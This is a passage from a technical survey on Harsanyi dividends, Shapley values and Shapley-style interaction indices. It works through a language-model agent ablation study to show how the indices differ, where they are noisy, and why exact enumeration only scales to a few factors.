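The dividends are specific to one model and one task. Liu also scored Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family, on HotpotQA. Those scores give dividends of +0.023 for T and SR, +0.094 for T and R, +0.032 for SR and R, and −0.054 for the triple. All four interactions have the opposite sign from the smaller model's. The larger model's scores also come from a single seed, so some of the reversals could be due to chance.

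### Effects against an empty background

The formula for a(S) uses only the scores of subsets of S, so the dividend measures how the factors in S act together when all other factors are absent. Their joint effect may differ when other factors are present.

SR and R have a dividend of −0.048, measured without T. With T present in all four measurements, their interaction is 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126. The two components therefore interfere with each other when the agent has no tools but support each other when it does. The dividend of the triple is the difference between the two interactions, 0.126 − (−0.048) = 0.174. In general, adding a factor x to a combination S gives a dividend equal to the interaction of S with x present minus the interaction of S with x absent, which Ren, Gao and colleagues list as the recursive property.

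An interaction measured while other factors are present is a discrete derivative, and the dividend is the special case in which no other factors are present. The choice of background also explains a discrepancy in Liu's discussion of the triple. Liu compares the triple's score of 0.271 with a "pairwise prediction" of about 0.145. That prediction matches 0.217 + 0.212 − 0.284, the score expected if SR and R did not interact in the presence of T. The gap of 0.126 is the discrete derivative with T present. The prediction that corresponds to the triple's dividend is 0.097.

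Liu's other two components, planning and memory, were absent from all eight measurements. If the planning block is present in all eight, the interaction of T, SR and R is 0.163, close to the 0.174 without it. If the memory block is present instead, the interaction is −0.003. The three components therefore appear to have a strong joint effect only in an agent without the memory block. The dividend of the triple alone does not show this, but the full list of 32 dividends does, because it includes the dividend of −0.177 for the combination of T, SR, R and memory.

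Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that dividends are the only method of assigning interactions to all combinations that meets four conditions. Three of the conditions are efficiency, a value of 0 for any combination that contains a factor with no effect, and a weak form of linearity. The fourth, the baseline test, requires a value of 0 for a combination if its members never change the score while every other factor is at its baseline. They argue that a factor at its baseline is absent, and that factors with no effect unless others are present do not interact in and of themselves.

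The proof is sound, but the fourth condition assumes an empty background. Suppose a model answers correctly only when it has documents A, B and C. Each pair then has a dividend of 0, and the whole effect is assigned to the triple. This is a sensible way to divide the score, but the pair's dividend of 0 doesn't show that A and B depend on each other in the full prompt, where C is present. For prompts in everyday use, the full input is often the more relevant background, because users never see the model respond to an almost empty prompt.

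### Exact reconstruction holds for any function

The proof that dividends add up to the scores uses nothing about language models. It doesn't even require the scores to come from a model. Suppose someone rolls a die eight times and writes the results down as the scores of A, B and C:

| Factors present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
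| Dividend | 3 | −2 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 | 6 |

The dividends reconstruct all eight rolls exactly. For example, the roll for B and C is 3 + 3 + 1 − 6 = 1. The largest effects are a conflict between B and C and a synergy of all three factors, even though the die has no mechanism that combines factors.

Ren, Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from exact reconstruction. They arrange a neural network's dividends as a graph in which each combination of inputs is a cause that contributes its dividend to the output. They prove that the graph matches the network on all 2^n masked versions of an input, and take this as a guarantee that the graph encodes "the same logic" as the network. They also say the graph can predict the network's output on masked inputs. With the full set of dividends, however, each prediction depends on the output it is supposed to predict, because the formula for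 a(S) includes v(S).

Their own method for choosing baselines adjusts the baseline values to obtain a simpler set of dividends, and they note that the reconstruction error remains zero throughout. Two baselines can therefore give different graphs for the same network and input, each matching its own set of masked outputs perfectly. This is another reason to doubt that a perfect match reveals the network's logic, since both graphs would then have to be right.

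Different calculations can also produce the same dividends. For example, suppose one program returns the larger of two inputs, and another computes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. If each input is either 0 or 1, both programs return 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. Both programs therefore have dividends of 1, 1 and −1. These are the coefficients in the second program's formula, but the first program doesn't multiply or subtract.

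Dividends are the only coefficients that reconstruct every score from AND conditions, but expansions built from other functions can also reconstruct every score. The Fourier expansion, for example, uses products of +1 for a present factor and −1 for an absent one. The complementary pair, with gains of 0, 0, 0 and 4, has one non-zero dividend, 4 for the pair. The Fourier expansion of the same gains has four coefficients of 1: a constant, one for each factor and one for the pair. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) notes that an AND condition on d inputs always needs all 2^d Fourier coefficients.

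For a score that is 1 when an odd number of three factors is present and 0 otherwise, the Fourier expansion is instead the shorter one. It has two non-zero coefficients, while the Harsanyi expansion has seven non-zero dividends: 1 for each factor, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple. An expansion based on OR conditions, which Li and Zhang (2023) define in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, is also exact. How complicated a model looks therefore depends partly on the type of expansion.

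Exact reconstruction is still useful for bookkeeping because it ensures that the dividends preserve every measurement, which a list of single-factor contributions generally cannot do. Ren, Li and colleagues are right that this sets dividends apart from methods that give each input one number. But a result is evidence about how a model works only if it could have turned out otherwise. Li and Zhang accept that there was no solid guarantee that such interactions represent meaningful concepts, and propose further requirements to test in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023). Ren, Gao and colleagues list three properties that interactions should have: few of them should be large, they should match the output on every masked input, and the large ones should recur across similar inputs. The match follows from the algebra, so only the other two properties can count as evidence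 about the model.

Restricting which dividends can be non-zero turns the identity into a testable claim. Ten factors have 1,023 non-empty combinations, each with its own dividend. If only single factors and pairs had non-zero dividends, 55 dividends and the baseline score would determine all 1,024 scores. An investigator could calculate those dividends from the scores of subsets with at most two factors, then check whether they predict the scores of larger subsets. Randomly generated scores would almost always fail this test.

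## Shapley values and Shapley-style interaction indices

Ten factors have 1,023 dividends, too many to read one by one. To shorten the list, an investigator must redistribute the dividends of large combinations to smaller ones or to single factors. The Shapley value redistributes them to single factors. Interaction indices also assign values to pairs, or to combinations up to a chosen order. They differ mainly in how much of each larger combination's dividend they assign to a pair.

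### Averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose an investigator starts with the bare prompt of Liu's agent and adds tool use (T), structured reasoning (SR) and reflection (R) one at a time. Each component gets credit for the change in score when it arrives. If T arrives first, it raises F1 from 0.047 to 0.284 and gets 0.237. If it arrives last, it raises F1 from 0.054 to 0.271 and gets 0.217. Three components can arrive in six orders:

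| Order of arrival | Credit to T | Credit to SR | Credit to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, SR, R | 0.237 | −0.067 | 0.054 |
| T, R, SR | 0.237 | 0.059 | −0.072 |
| SR, T, R | 0.118 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| SR, R, T | 0.217 | 0.052 | −0.045 |
| R, T, SR | 0.162 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| R, SR, T | 0.217 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.198 | 0.027 | −0.001 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. The contributions in each order add up to 0.224, the full gain, because every step starts from the score where the previous one ended. The averages therefore also add up to 0.224, which proves efficiency.

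Listing every order soon becomes impractical, since ten factors have 3,628,800 of them. But a factor's credit depends only on which factors are already present, not on the order in which they came. If the set S comes before factor i, its members can arrive in |S|! orders, and the factors after i can arrive in (n − 1 − |S|)! orders. This gives the usual formula:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every subset S that excludes i

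For T, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to arriving first, 1/3 to arriving last, and 1/6 each to arriving just after SR or just after R.

### Splitting each dividend

The dividends lead to the same values. T keeps its own dividend, half of each pair dividend it shares, and a third of the triple's:

φ(T) = 0.237 + ½(−0.119 − 0.075) + ⅓(0.174) = 0.198

In general, φ(i) is the sum of a(S)/|S| over every combination S that contains i.

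The two calculations agree because each member of S is equally likely to arrive last in a random order. The dividend of S enters the score when the last member arrives, and that member gets all of it, so each member's average share is 1/|S|. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) uses this argument to settle a conjecture from climate science. Climate modellers had one method that averaged over orders of change and another that split each interaction equally among causes such as carbon dioxide and ice sheets. In 2021 Lunt and colleagues showed that the methods agreed for up to four factors and conjectured that they always would. Jansma recognised that both compute the Shapley value.

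The second calculation also shows that a Shapley value can hide effects that offset each other. R's value is near zero because its contributions of 0.003 from its own dividend, −0.062 from pairs and 0.058 from the triple nearly cancel. R still affects the agent, lowering the score by 0.072 when added to T and raising it by 0.054 when added to T and SR.

### The choice of factors changes the values

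Liu calculated Shapley values for all five components, including memory and planning:

| Component | Value among three components | Value among five components |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.198 | 0.177 |
| SR | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| R | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Memory | – | −0.016 |
| Planning | – | −0.029 |

T's value falls because it now receives half of its negative pair dividends with memory (−0.132) and planning (−0.043). Dividends from larger combinations offset part of this loss. The total gain also changes, since the agent with all five components scores only 0.210, which is 0.163 above the bare prompt. The two columns divide different gains, so neither is more correct.

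Liu describes T as capturing 70 per cent of the total value. To get this figure, Liu divides T's value by the sum of the absolute values of all five contributions, so memory and planning increase the denominator even though their contributions are negative. T's value is 109 per cent of the actual gain.

Planning's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.055 to −0.003, so its negative value is unlikely to come entirely from the choice of questions. That value is an average over backgrounds, and planning can still raise the score in a particular one. Adding it to T, memory and SR raises the score from 0.183 to 0.210. The values also depend on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, R's value is 0.065 instead of 0.004, and planning's is −0.057.

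### An average interaction for each pair

Interaction indices apply the same kind of averaging to joint effects. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write a broad family of them as weighted sums of discrete derivatives, the interactions measured with other factors present. With three components, each pair has only two backgrounds:

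| Pair | Interaction without the third component | Interaction with the third component |
|---|---|---|
| T and SR | −0.119 | +0.055 |
| T and R | −0.075 | +0.099 |
| SR and R | −0.048 | +0.126 |

The first column contains the pair dividends. Adding the triple's dividend of 0.174 gives the second column.

Guillermo Owen proposed the Shapley interaction index for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger combinations in 1999. The index treats the members of S as a single player, places that player in a random order with the other factors, and averages the discrete derivative of S over the sets of factors that come before it. Each such set K has weight |K|! (n − |S| − |K|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!. With three components, the joined pair comes before or after the third equally often, so the index is the average of the two columns: −0.032 for T and SR, 0.012 for T and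 R, and 0.039 for SR and R.

Grabisch and Roubens derived this index from linearity, symmetry, the dummy property, a recursive axiom and the requirement that the index of a single factor equal its Shapley value. Under the recursive axiom, the index of a pair is one member's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. With only T and SR varying, SR's Shapley value is 0.0315 if R is always present and −0.0075 if R is always absent, so the index of the pair is 0.039.

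The Banzhaf interaction index gives every background the same weight, 1/2^(n−|S|). The three pair values are the same here because each pair has only two backgrounds. The single values differ from Shapley's. They are 0.184 for T, 0.012 for SR and −0.015 for R, and they add up to about 0.18 rather than 0.224.

The Banzhaf index lacks efficiency but satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if the investigator merges two factors into one, the merged factor's value equals the sum of their separate values. Merging SR and R gives a factor with a Banzhaf value of −0.003, the sum of 0.012 and −0.015. The merged factor's Shapley value is also −0.003, but the separate Shapley values of SR and R sum to 0.026. Their Shapley credit therefore depends on whether they count as one component or two, the same conflict that Zheng and colleagues found with "raining". An investigator who cannot justify a particular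 grouping has a reason to report Banzhaf values as well.

### Making the numbers add up

The Shapley interaction index does not divide the score among single components and pairs. In the complementary pair with gains of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the Shapley values are 2 and 2 and the pair's index is 4, so they add up to 8 instead of 4. This happens because the pair's dividend is included in both the single values and the pair's index. For the agent's three components, the single and pair values add up to 0.243 instead of 0.224.

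This excess can grow with the number of factors. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) considers a score that is 1 when all n factors are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a Shapley interaction index of 1/(n − 1), so the pair values add up to n/2. With 20 factors, they total 10, although the score never exceeds 1.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) describes n-Shapley values, which remove the double counting. Here n is the highest order in the explanation, not the number of factors. At order two, each pair keeps its Shapley interaction index, and each factor's single value is its Shapley value minus half the index of every pair that contains it. For the complementary pair, both single values are 0 and the pair value is 4. In the agent, T becomes 0.208, SR 0.023 and R −0.026.

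Moving to order three lowers each pair's value by half of the triple's dividend and raises each single value by a sixth of it. For the agent, this recovers all seven dividends. The multipliers, −1/2 and 1/6, are Bernoulli numbers.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to the order-two correction because it can distort simple effects. In their example, three factors each add 1, and a further amount c appears when all three are present. The corrected single values are 1 − c/6, so they are negative when c exceeds 6, even though each factor adds 1 on its own. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its formula.) The same thing happens to R, whose dividend of 0.003 becomes −0.026 after a sixth of 0.174 is subtracted.

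Their alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, gives each combination below the highest order, k, only its own dividend. Combinations of order k keep their own dividends, and the dividend of each larger combination is split equally among the order-k combinations inside it. When k is 2, for example, each of a triple's three pairs receives a third of the triple's dividend. In the agent, the single values remain 0.237, 0.052 and 0.003, and the pair values are −0.061, −0.017 and 0.010. All six values sum to 0.224.

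Linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and efficiency do not uniquely determine an index once pairs are involved, because a triple's dividend could go to its pairs, its single members or both. Dhamdhere and colleagues add an interaction distribution axiom, which prevents a pure joint effect from being passed down to combinations below order k. A larger combination's dividend can then go only to combinations of order k, and by symmetry each gets an equal share. Linearity extends this result to every other score, since each is a weighted sum of pure joint effects.

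*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) fits single and pair values so that their sums over each subset S approximate the measured score v(S). The fit must be exact for the bare and full inputs, and it minimises the weighted squared error on the other subsets. A subset of size s has weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) s (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. Tsai et al. prove that these weights give the only index in their regression family that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and efficiency. With single factors only, the same regression gives the Shapley values.

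For three factors, Faith-Shap gives the same values as the n-Shapley rule at order two. Its predictions are 0.029 too low for each component alone and 0.029 too high for each pair, so the error from omitting the triple is spread evenly over all six intermediate scores. The Shapley-Taylor values predict each single component exactly but every pair 0.058 too high, which gives twice the total squared error of Faith-Shap. With four factors, Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley rule differ, because a pair receives 3/10 of a four-way dividend under Faith-Shap and 1/3 under the n-Shapley rule.

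| Method, up to pairs | T | SR | R | T and SR | T and R | SR and R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 0.237 | 0.052 | 0.003 | −0.119 | −0.075 | −0.048 | 0.050 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.198 | 0.027 | −0.001 | −0.032 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.243 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.184 | 0.012 | −0.015 | −0.032 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.200 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.237 | 0.052 | 0.003 | −0.061 | −0.017 | 0.010 | 0.224 |
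| Faith-Shap and n-Shapley | 0.208 | 0.023 | −0.026 | −0.032 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.224 |

The dividends sum to 0.224 only when the triple's 0.174 is included, while the last two rows sum to 0.224 without a separate term for the triple. In those two rows, adding half of each pair's number to each of its members also gives the Shapley values. For T, the Shapley-Taylor numbers give 0.237 + ½(−0.061 − 0.017) = 0.198, and the Faith-Shap numbers give 0.208 + ½(−0.032 + 0.012) = 0.198.

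Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, explain what each half of a Shapley-Taylor pair value means. They calculate T's Shapley value with different sets of other components available, then treat those values as a new game among the other components. In that game, SR's Shapley value is −0.0305, half the pair value of −0.061 for T and SR. Making SR available therefore lowers T's credit by 0.0305 on average, and making T available lowers SR's credit by the same amount.

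### Why SR and R change sign

SR and R interfere with each other according to their dividend of −0.048, but support each other according to every index in the table. The dividend and the indices use the same measurements and differ only in the weight they give to backgrounds that include T. If T is present with probability t, the average interaction between SR and R is −0.048 + 0.174t, which is negative when t is small and positive once t exceeds about 0.28.

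Each index corresponds to a particular way of choosing t. Suppose each factor arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, with all times equally likely. In the Shapley interaction index, the pair arrives together at time t, which averages 1/2, and each other factor has arrived by then with probability t. In the Shapley-Taylor index, the background contains only factors that arrived before both members of the pair, so t is the earlier of the pair's two arrival times and averages 1/3. The dividend sets t to 0, and the Banzhaf index sets it to 1/2. Faith-Shap gives most weight to middle values of t, with an average of 1/2.

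| Method, for pairs at order two | Weight given to each t | Share of a triple's dividend | Share of a four-way dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | Only t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − t) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | 6t(1 − t) | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| Shapley interaction | 1 for all t | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | Only t = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The shares also explain the signs of the other pairs. The value for T and R is positive only if the pair receives more than 43 per cent of the triple's dividend, so it is negative under Shapley-Taylor and positive under the other three indices. T and SR would need 68 per cent, so their value is negative under all four.

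The positive sign for SR and R is weak evidence about the agent itself, because it depends on one seed. To measure their interaction with T present, Liu reran the four necessary configurations over ten seeds. The mean scores were 0.233 for T alone, 0.215 with SR, 0.193 with R and 0.220 with both, so the interaction is 0.045 instead of 0.126. If the interaction without T stays at −0.048, the Shapley interaction index falls to about zero and the Shapley-Taylor value to −0.017. The bootstrap interval for the triple's dividend, 0.004 to 0.352, also includes values too small to make either index positive.

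### Choosing an index

The right index depends on the question. Dividends suit questions about a nearly bare prompt, while discrete derivatives taken with all other components present suit questions about the finished prompt. The Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index can show whether two components tend to support each other across many configurations, but its values are not shares of the score.

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both divide the score, but they can divide it very differently for the same model behaviour. Suppose a model needs any two of three documents to answer correctly, so the score is 0 with fewer than two documents and 1 with two or more. At order two, Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each document and 1/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives 1/3 to each document and 0 to each pair. The Shapley interaction index also gives 0 to each pair, because two documents have an interaction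 of +1 without the third and −1 with it, which average to 0.

Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss this example as a majority vote and argue that pair values of zero are unexpected, since a majority only arises when factors combine. Their objection would be fair if zero meant that the documents never interact, but here zero is an average of complementarity and redundancy. Neither zero nor the value of 1/3 shows that the interaction changes sign between the two backgrounds. An investigator should look at the two backgrounds separately when the signs differ.

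Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours Faith-Shap over Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. A group of two or more earns 1 for each person but loses 0.2 for each pair, because some pairs fail to cooperate. All eleven together earn 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. At order two, Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, although every group of two to ten people earns a positive amount. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to construct the example.

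The difference comes from how heavily each method weights the baseline. If the investigator swaps the baseline and the full input, so that removing components becomes the change to explain, the Shapley interaction and Faith-Shap values for pairs stay the same. The Shapley-Taylor value for T and R changes from −0.017 to 0.041, because most of its weight now falls on backgrounds close to the full prompt. Shapley-Taylor is a reasonable choice when the baseline is a natural starting point, such as an agent with no optional components. Faith-Shap is safer when the baseline is an arbitrary mask and the investigator wants a short summary of all the scores.

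### Is equal splitting only a convention?

All the efficient methods above give equal shares of a joint effect to combinations of the same size. Belahcen and Mussard object that this ignores how the effect develops. In their loan example, having a bank account may make the interaction with credit history possible, so the bank account may deserve more than half of the joint effect.

Their objection is clearest for inputs that can change gradually. Suppose a joint effect equals x times y², and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. The effect rises to 1, and equal splitting gives each input 1/2. If the inputs instead rise together in small steps and each gets credit for the changes it causes, x gets 1/3 and y gets 2/3. Belahcen and Mussard divide each input's change into steps and treat the steps as players. With one step per input, their method gives the equal split. On a set of German credit applications,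 they report that taking the steps into account changed the ranking of features in 12.3 per cent of cases.

Equal splitting follows from the four axioms alone. In a unanimity game, the score is 1 when every member of a combination is present and 0 otherwise. Factors outside the combination never change the score, so they receive 0. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal values. Efficiency makes those values add up to 1, so each of the m members receives 1/m. Every score is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity extends the equal split to all scores.

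The dispute is then about the axioms, particularly symmetry. Always adding T first, SR second and R third would give them 0.237, −0.067 and 0.054, respectively. That rule satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null-player property, so only symmetry rules it out. Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two attributions is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

The symmetry axiom is easy to defend when the only measurements are scores with factors present or absent. The effects xy and xy² have the same four scores when each input is either 0 or 1, so these scores give no reason to favour y. This argument rests on missing information, so it does not show that both inputs play the same part in the model's calculation. Belahcen and Mussard can justify unequal shares because they take extra measurements between the endpoints, though they still apply the symmetry axiom to the individual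 steps.

Those extra measurements are often unavailable for text, since no prompt lies halfway between including a document and leaving it out. When an input has no valid intermediate value, Belahcen and Mussard use a weighted average of the scores with the input absent and present. If this is true of every input in a combination, their joint effect grows in proportion to the product of their positions between absent and present. Each input then receives an equal share of that effect, however many steps the investigator uses.

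## Why measuring every subset works only for a few factors

Exact enumeration measures the target score on every subset of the factors. Each added factor increases the number of model calls, the precision each score needs, and the number of results to interpret. For long prompts, the number of model calls sets the limit. Even with only five components, as in Liu's agent study, noise and the number of possible interactions restrict what the scores can show.

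### Each factor doubles the number of measurements

The times below assume one model call for each of the 2^n subsets and one second per call:

| Factors | Subsets | Time for the model calls | Subtractions to get all dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 seconds | 80 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 5,120 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days | about 10.5 million |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 34 years | about 16 billion |

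Most studies need more than one call per subset. Liu's 32 subsets, each run on 100 questions with up to four steps per question, took 3,200 agent runs and up to 12,800 model calls for a single benchmark. With ten components, the same design would take 102,400 runs. In Qin and colleagues' question about animals that do not lay eggs, the 13 words of the question and options give 8,192 masked prompts. Using five versions of the prompt template raised the total to 40,960 prompts for one question and one model.

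Running many prompts at once shortens the wait, but each added factor still doubles the number of prompts. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which compares the interactions in different language models, uses ten words from each prompt as factors and processes the 1,024 masked versions in batches of 512. The study left out larger models and closed commercial ones because of the computation required. A computer that handled a thousand prompts a second could measure only about ten more factors in the same time than one that handled one prompt a second. The faster computer would still take 12 days for 30 factors and 35 years for 40.

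Once the scores are known, calculating the dividends takes little computation. The efficient method handles one factor at a time. For tool use (T), structured reasoning (SR) and reflection (R) in Liu's agent, the first round subtracts each score without T from the matching score with T. T raises F1 by 0.237 alone, by 0.118 when SR is present, by 0.162 when R is present and by 0.217 when both are. The second round subtracts the gain without SR from the gain with SR, which gives 0.118 − 0.237 = −0.119 without R and 0.217 − 0.162 = 0.055 with R. The third round subtracts the result without R from the result with R, which gives the dividend of the triple, 0.055 − (−0.119) = 0.174.

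Each round needs 2^(n−1) subtractions, and there is one round per factor, so the total is n × 2^(n−1) subtractions. For 20 factors, an ordinary computer can do this in about a second. Applying the formula for a(S) separately to every subset would involve 3^20 terms, or about 3.5 billion.

### Errors grow with the order of the interaction

Suppose the scores have independent random errors, each with variance s². A dividend of order k adds or subtracts 2^k scores. The variances add up in either case, so the dividend has a variance of 2^k × s². Its standard error is 2^(k/2) × s, which doubles each time the order rises by two.

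When accuracy is near 0.5 and each subset is scored on 100 questions, the standard error is 0.10 for a pair's dividend, 0.14 for a triple's, 0.28 at order five and 1.6 at order ten. The last figure is larger than the entire range of accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05, the standard error of a single score, would take 102,400 questions for each of the 1,024 subsets, or about 105 million answers. The number of subsets and the number of questions needed per subset both grow as 2^n, so the total number of answers needed for the highest-order dividend grows as 4^n.

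*SPEX* reports that an earlier algorithm, which searched for large dividends directly, fails in practice because the dividends amplify noise. *SPEX* uses the Fourier expansion instead. This helps with low-order effects, because a pair's dividend uses only four scores, while a Fourier coefficient averages the scores from every background, with plus and minus signs. Averaging over backgrounds also makes the Banzhaf interaction index less noisy, with a variance of s²/2 for a pair among five factors, compared with 4s² for the dividend. The Fourier expansion has no such advantage for a single ten-way effect among ten factors. Each coefficient averages all 1,024 scores, so its standard error is s/32, compared with 32s for the order-ten dividend. But an effect of size 1 produces coefficients of only 1/1,024, so the ratio of effect to error is the same in both.

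Using the same questions for every subset removes some of the error. A hard question tends to lower all the scores, and a shift shared by every score cancels because a dividend has as many plus signs as minus signs. If the errors in any two scores have correlation r, the dividend's variance becomes (1 − r) × 2^k × s². A correlation of 0.75 would halve the standard error at every order, but the error would still grow with order at the same rate.

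The log-odds of a fixed answer hardly vary between runs, so s is close to zero. But small irregularities in how a model responds to masked text still accumulate in the same way. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* treats fluctuations in each score of up to 1 per cent of the total gain as noise. Independent random changes of that size in all 1,024 scores would typically change the order-ten dividend by about 32 per cent of the total gain.

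This may partly explain why Qin and colleagues found that high-order interactions changed most when they altered a prompt's formatting. They conclude that the model's complex patterns are unstable. But if new formatting shifts every score slightly and irregularly, high-order dividends will change most even if the model has no special difficulty with complex patterns.

### Checking the agent's triple

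Liu calculated the triple's dividend separately for each of the 100 questions, to account for the shared questions, then used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions, to get a 95 per cent interval of 0.004 to 0.352. The dividend has a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of 0.89 across questions, so the mean has a standard error of 0.089 and lies about two standard errors above zero. A standard t interval would run from −0.002 to 0.352, so whether the interval excludes zero depends on the method.

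Sharing the questions helped little, reducing the variance by at most 18 per cent. With eight independent scores between 0 and 1 with these averages, the standard deviation could be at most 0.99, and the observed value was 0.89.

The interval also covers only the choice of questions, not the random seed. T alone scored 0.284 in the original run but averaged 0.233 over ten seeds. Every dividend that includes T uses this score, so replacing 0.284 with 0.233 and leaving the other seven scores unchanged would lower the triple's dividend from 0.174 to 0.123.

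The interaction between SR and R with T present shrinks even more, from 0.126 on the original seed to 0.045 averaged over ten seeds. The ten include the original, so the other nine average 0.036. The standard deviations between seeds range from 0.027 to 0.044 for these four configurations. If the configurations' errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 0.07 on one seed and 0.022 over ten. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and the more precise ten-seed estimate is about two standard errors above zero.

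Liu gives ten-seed means only for the configurations with T, so the triple's dividend depends on single-seed scores for the four without it. Subtracting the single-seed interaction without T (−0.048) from the ten-seed interaction with T (0.045) gives a dividend of 0.093, about half the published figure. The synergy may be real, but its size is very uncertain.

More seeds would not remove the effect of wording. When Liu paraphrased the instructions in three ways, T alone beat the full set of five components every time, by 3 to 20 per cent. But the ranking of the six configurations tested was much less stable, with correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49 between versions. The order of the components in the prompt also had a large effect. The best and worst orders for planning and T differed by 62 per cent.

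### More interactions than the data can support

Five factors have 26 possible interactions, ten have 1,013, and 20 have more than a million. If none were real, testing each at the 5 per cent level would produce, on average, about one false discovery for five factors, 51 for ten and 52,000 for 20. Adding OR conditions doubles the number of coefficients. With ten words, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* obtains 2,048 coefficients from 1,024 scores. The scores alone cannot determine that many coefficients uniquely, so the method chooses the set with the smallest total absolute effect.

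Liu describes the triple as the largest single interaction effect in the data. Picking the largest of 26 makes a chance result more likely. If all 26 were truly zero and their errors were independent, at least one would have a 74 per cent chance of passing a test at the 5 per cent level. This figure is only a rough guide, because dividends share scores and so their errors are not independent, but it supports Liu's decision to call the result exploratory.

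Because dividends are computed from shared scores, they can also show patterns that look systematic. In Liu's 32 scores, nine of the ten pair dividends are negative, all ten triple dividends are positive, all five four-way dividends are negative, and the five-way dividend is positive. If the score of T alone is too high, the error lowers the pair dividends that include T, raises the triples that include it, lowers the four-way dividends that include it, and raises the five-way dividend. A real effect could produce the same alternation, for example if adding anything to T reduced the score by a fixed amount. The signs of many dividends are therefore not independent evidence.

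The same problem affects Liu's test of diminishing returns. For each component, Liu compared the gain from adding it to a smaller set with the gain from adding it to a larger set containing the smaller one. In 183 of 325 comparisons, the gain was greater in the larger set, the reverse of diminishing returns. The 95 per cent interval for this share is 43 to 66 per cent, which includes an even split. Each of the 32 scores appears in about 41 comparisons. In one reversal that looks striking, SR lowers the score by 0.068 when added to T but raises it by 0.094 when added to T, R and planning. However, none of the 20 largest reversals remains significant after correction for 325 tests.

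Liu relies more on the median ratio of gains, which is 0.52, while diminishing returns would require at least 1. Noise lowers this ratio too, because when the true gains are close to zero, the ratio of two noisy gains is negative about as often as it is positive.

Liu also tested the interactions with regression, since useful ones should improve predictions. The first model gives each component a fixed effect, and the second adds a term for each pair. R², the share of the variation in the 32 scores that a model accounts for, was 0.916 for the first and 0.937 for the second. Extra terms can never worsen the fit to the same data, so Liu then left out each configuration in turn and predicted its score from the other 31. R² on these predictions was 0.872 for the first model and 0.748 for the second.

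The drop follows from the number of coefficients. In a complete design with 32 configurations, leaving one out of the fit multiplies its prediction error by 1/(1 − c/32), where c is the number of coefficients. The pairwise model has 16, so errors double, squared errors quadruple, and R² falls from 0.937 to 1 − 4 × (1 − 0.937) = 0.748. To beat the simpler model on left-out configurations, the pairwise model would have needed an R² of about 0.968 on the original fit. Its ten pair terms explain only a quarter of the variation left over by the fixed effects, whereas ten terms would explain 38 per cent on average if that variation were pure noise.

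Liu concludes that interference is mainly additive and that developers can assess each component independently, but the second claim is too strong. Whether an agent has T accounts for 86 per cent of the variation, which leaves little for anything else to explain. Among the 16 configurations with T, the fixed effects of the other four components account for 37 per cent of the variation, and they predict an omitted configuration less accurately than the average of the other 15 does. These 16 scores have a standard deviation of 0.040, while repeated runs of one configuration typically have a standard deviation of 0.038 between seeds, so a single seed can barely distinguish the tool-using agents. The failure of the pairwise model shows that these data cannot support ten pair estimates, but the pairs may still interact. Neither model has a term for interactions among three components.

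### How many factors are practical

Published exact studies mostly use five to 15 factors. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) presents a neural network designed to produce exact Shapley values in a single run. The paper also calculates dividends by brute force, which it describes as workable for fewer than 16 inputs. For images of handwritten digits, it samples eight regions rather than using every pixel. *SPEX* puts the limit of existing interaction indices at about 20 inputs.

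| Study | Factors | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | 5 agent components | 32 |
| *HarsanyiNet* | 8 image regions | 256 |
| *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* | 10 words | 1,024 |
| Qin and colleagues | 13 words or phrases, in two examples | 8,192 |

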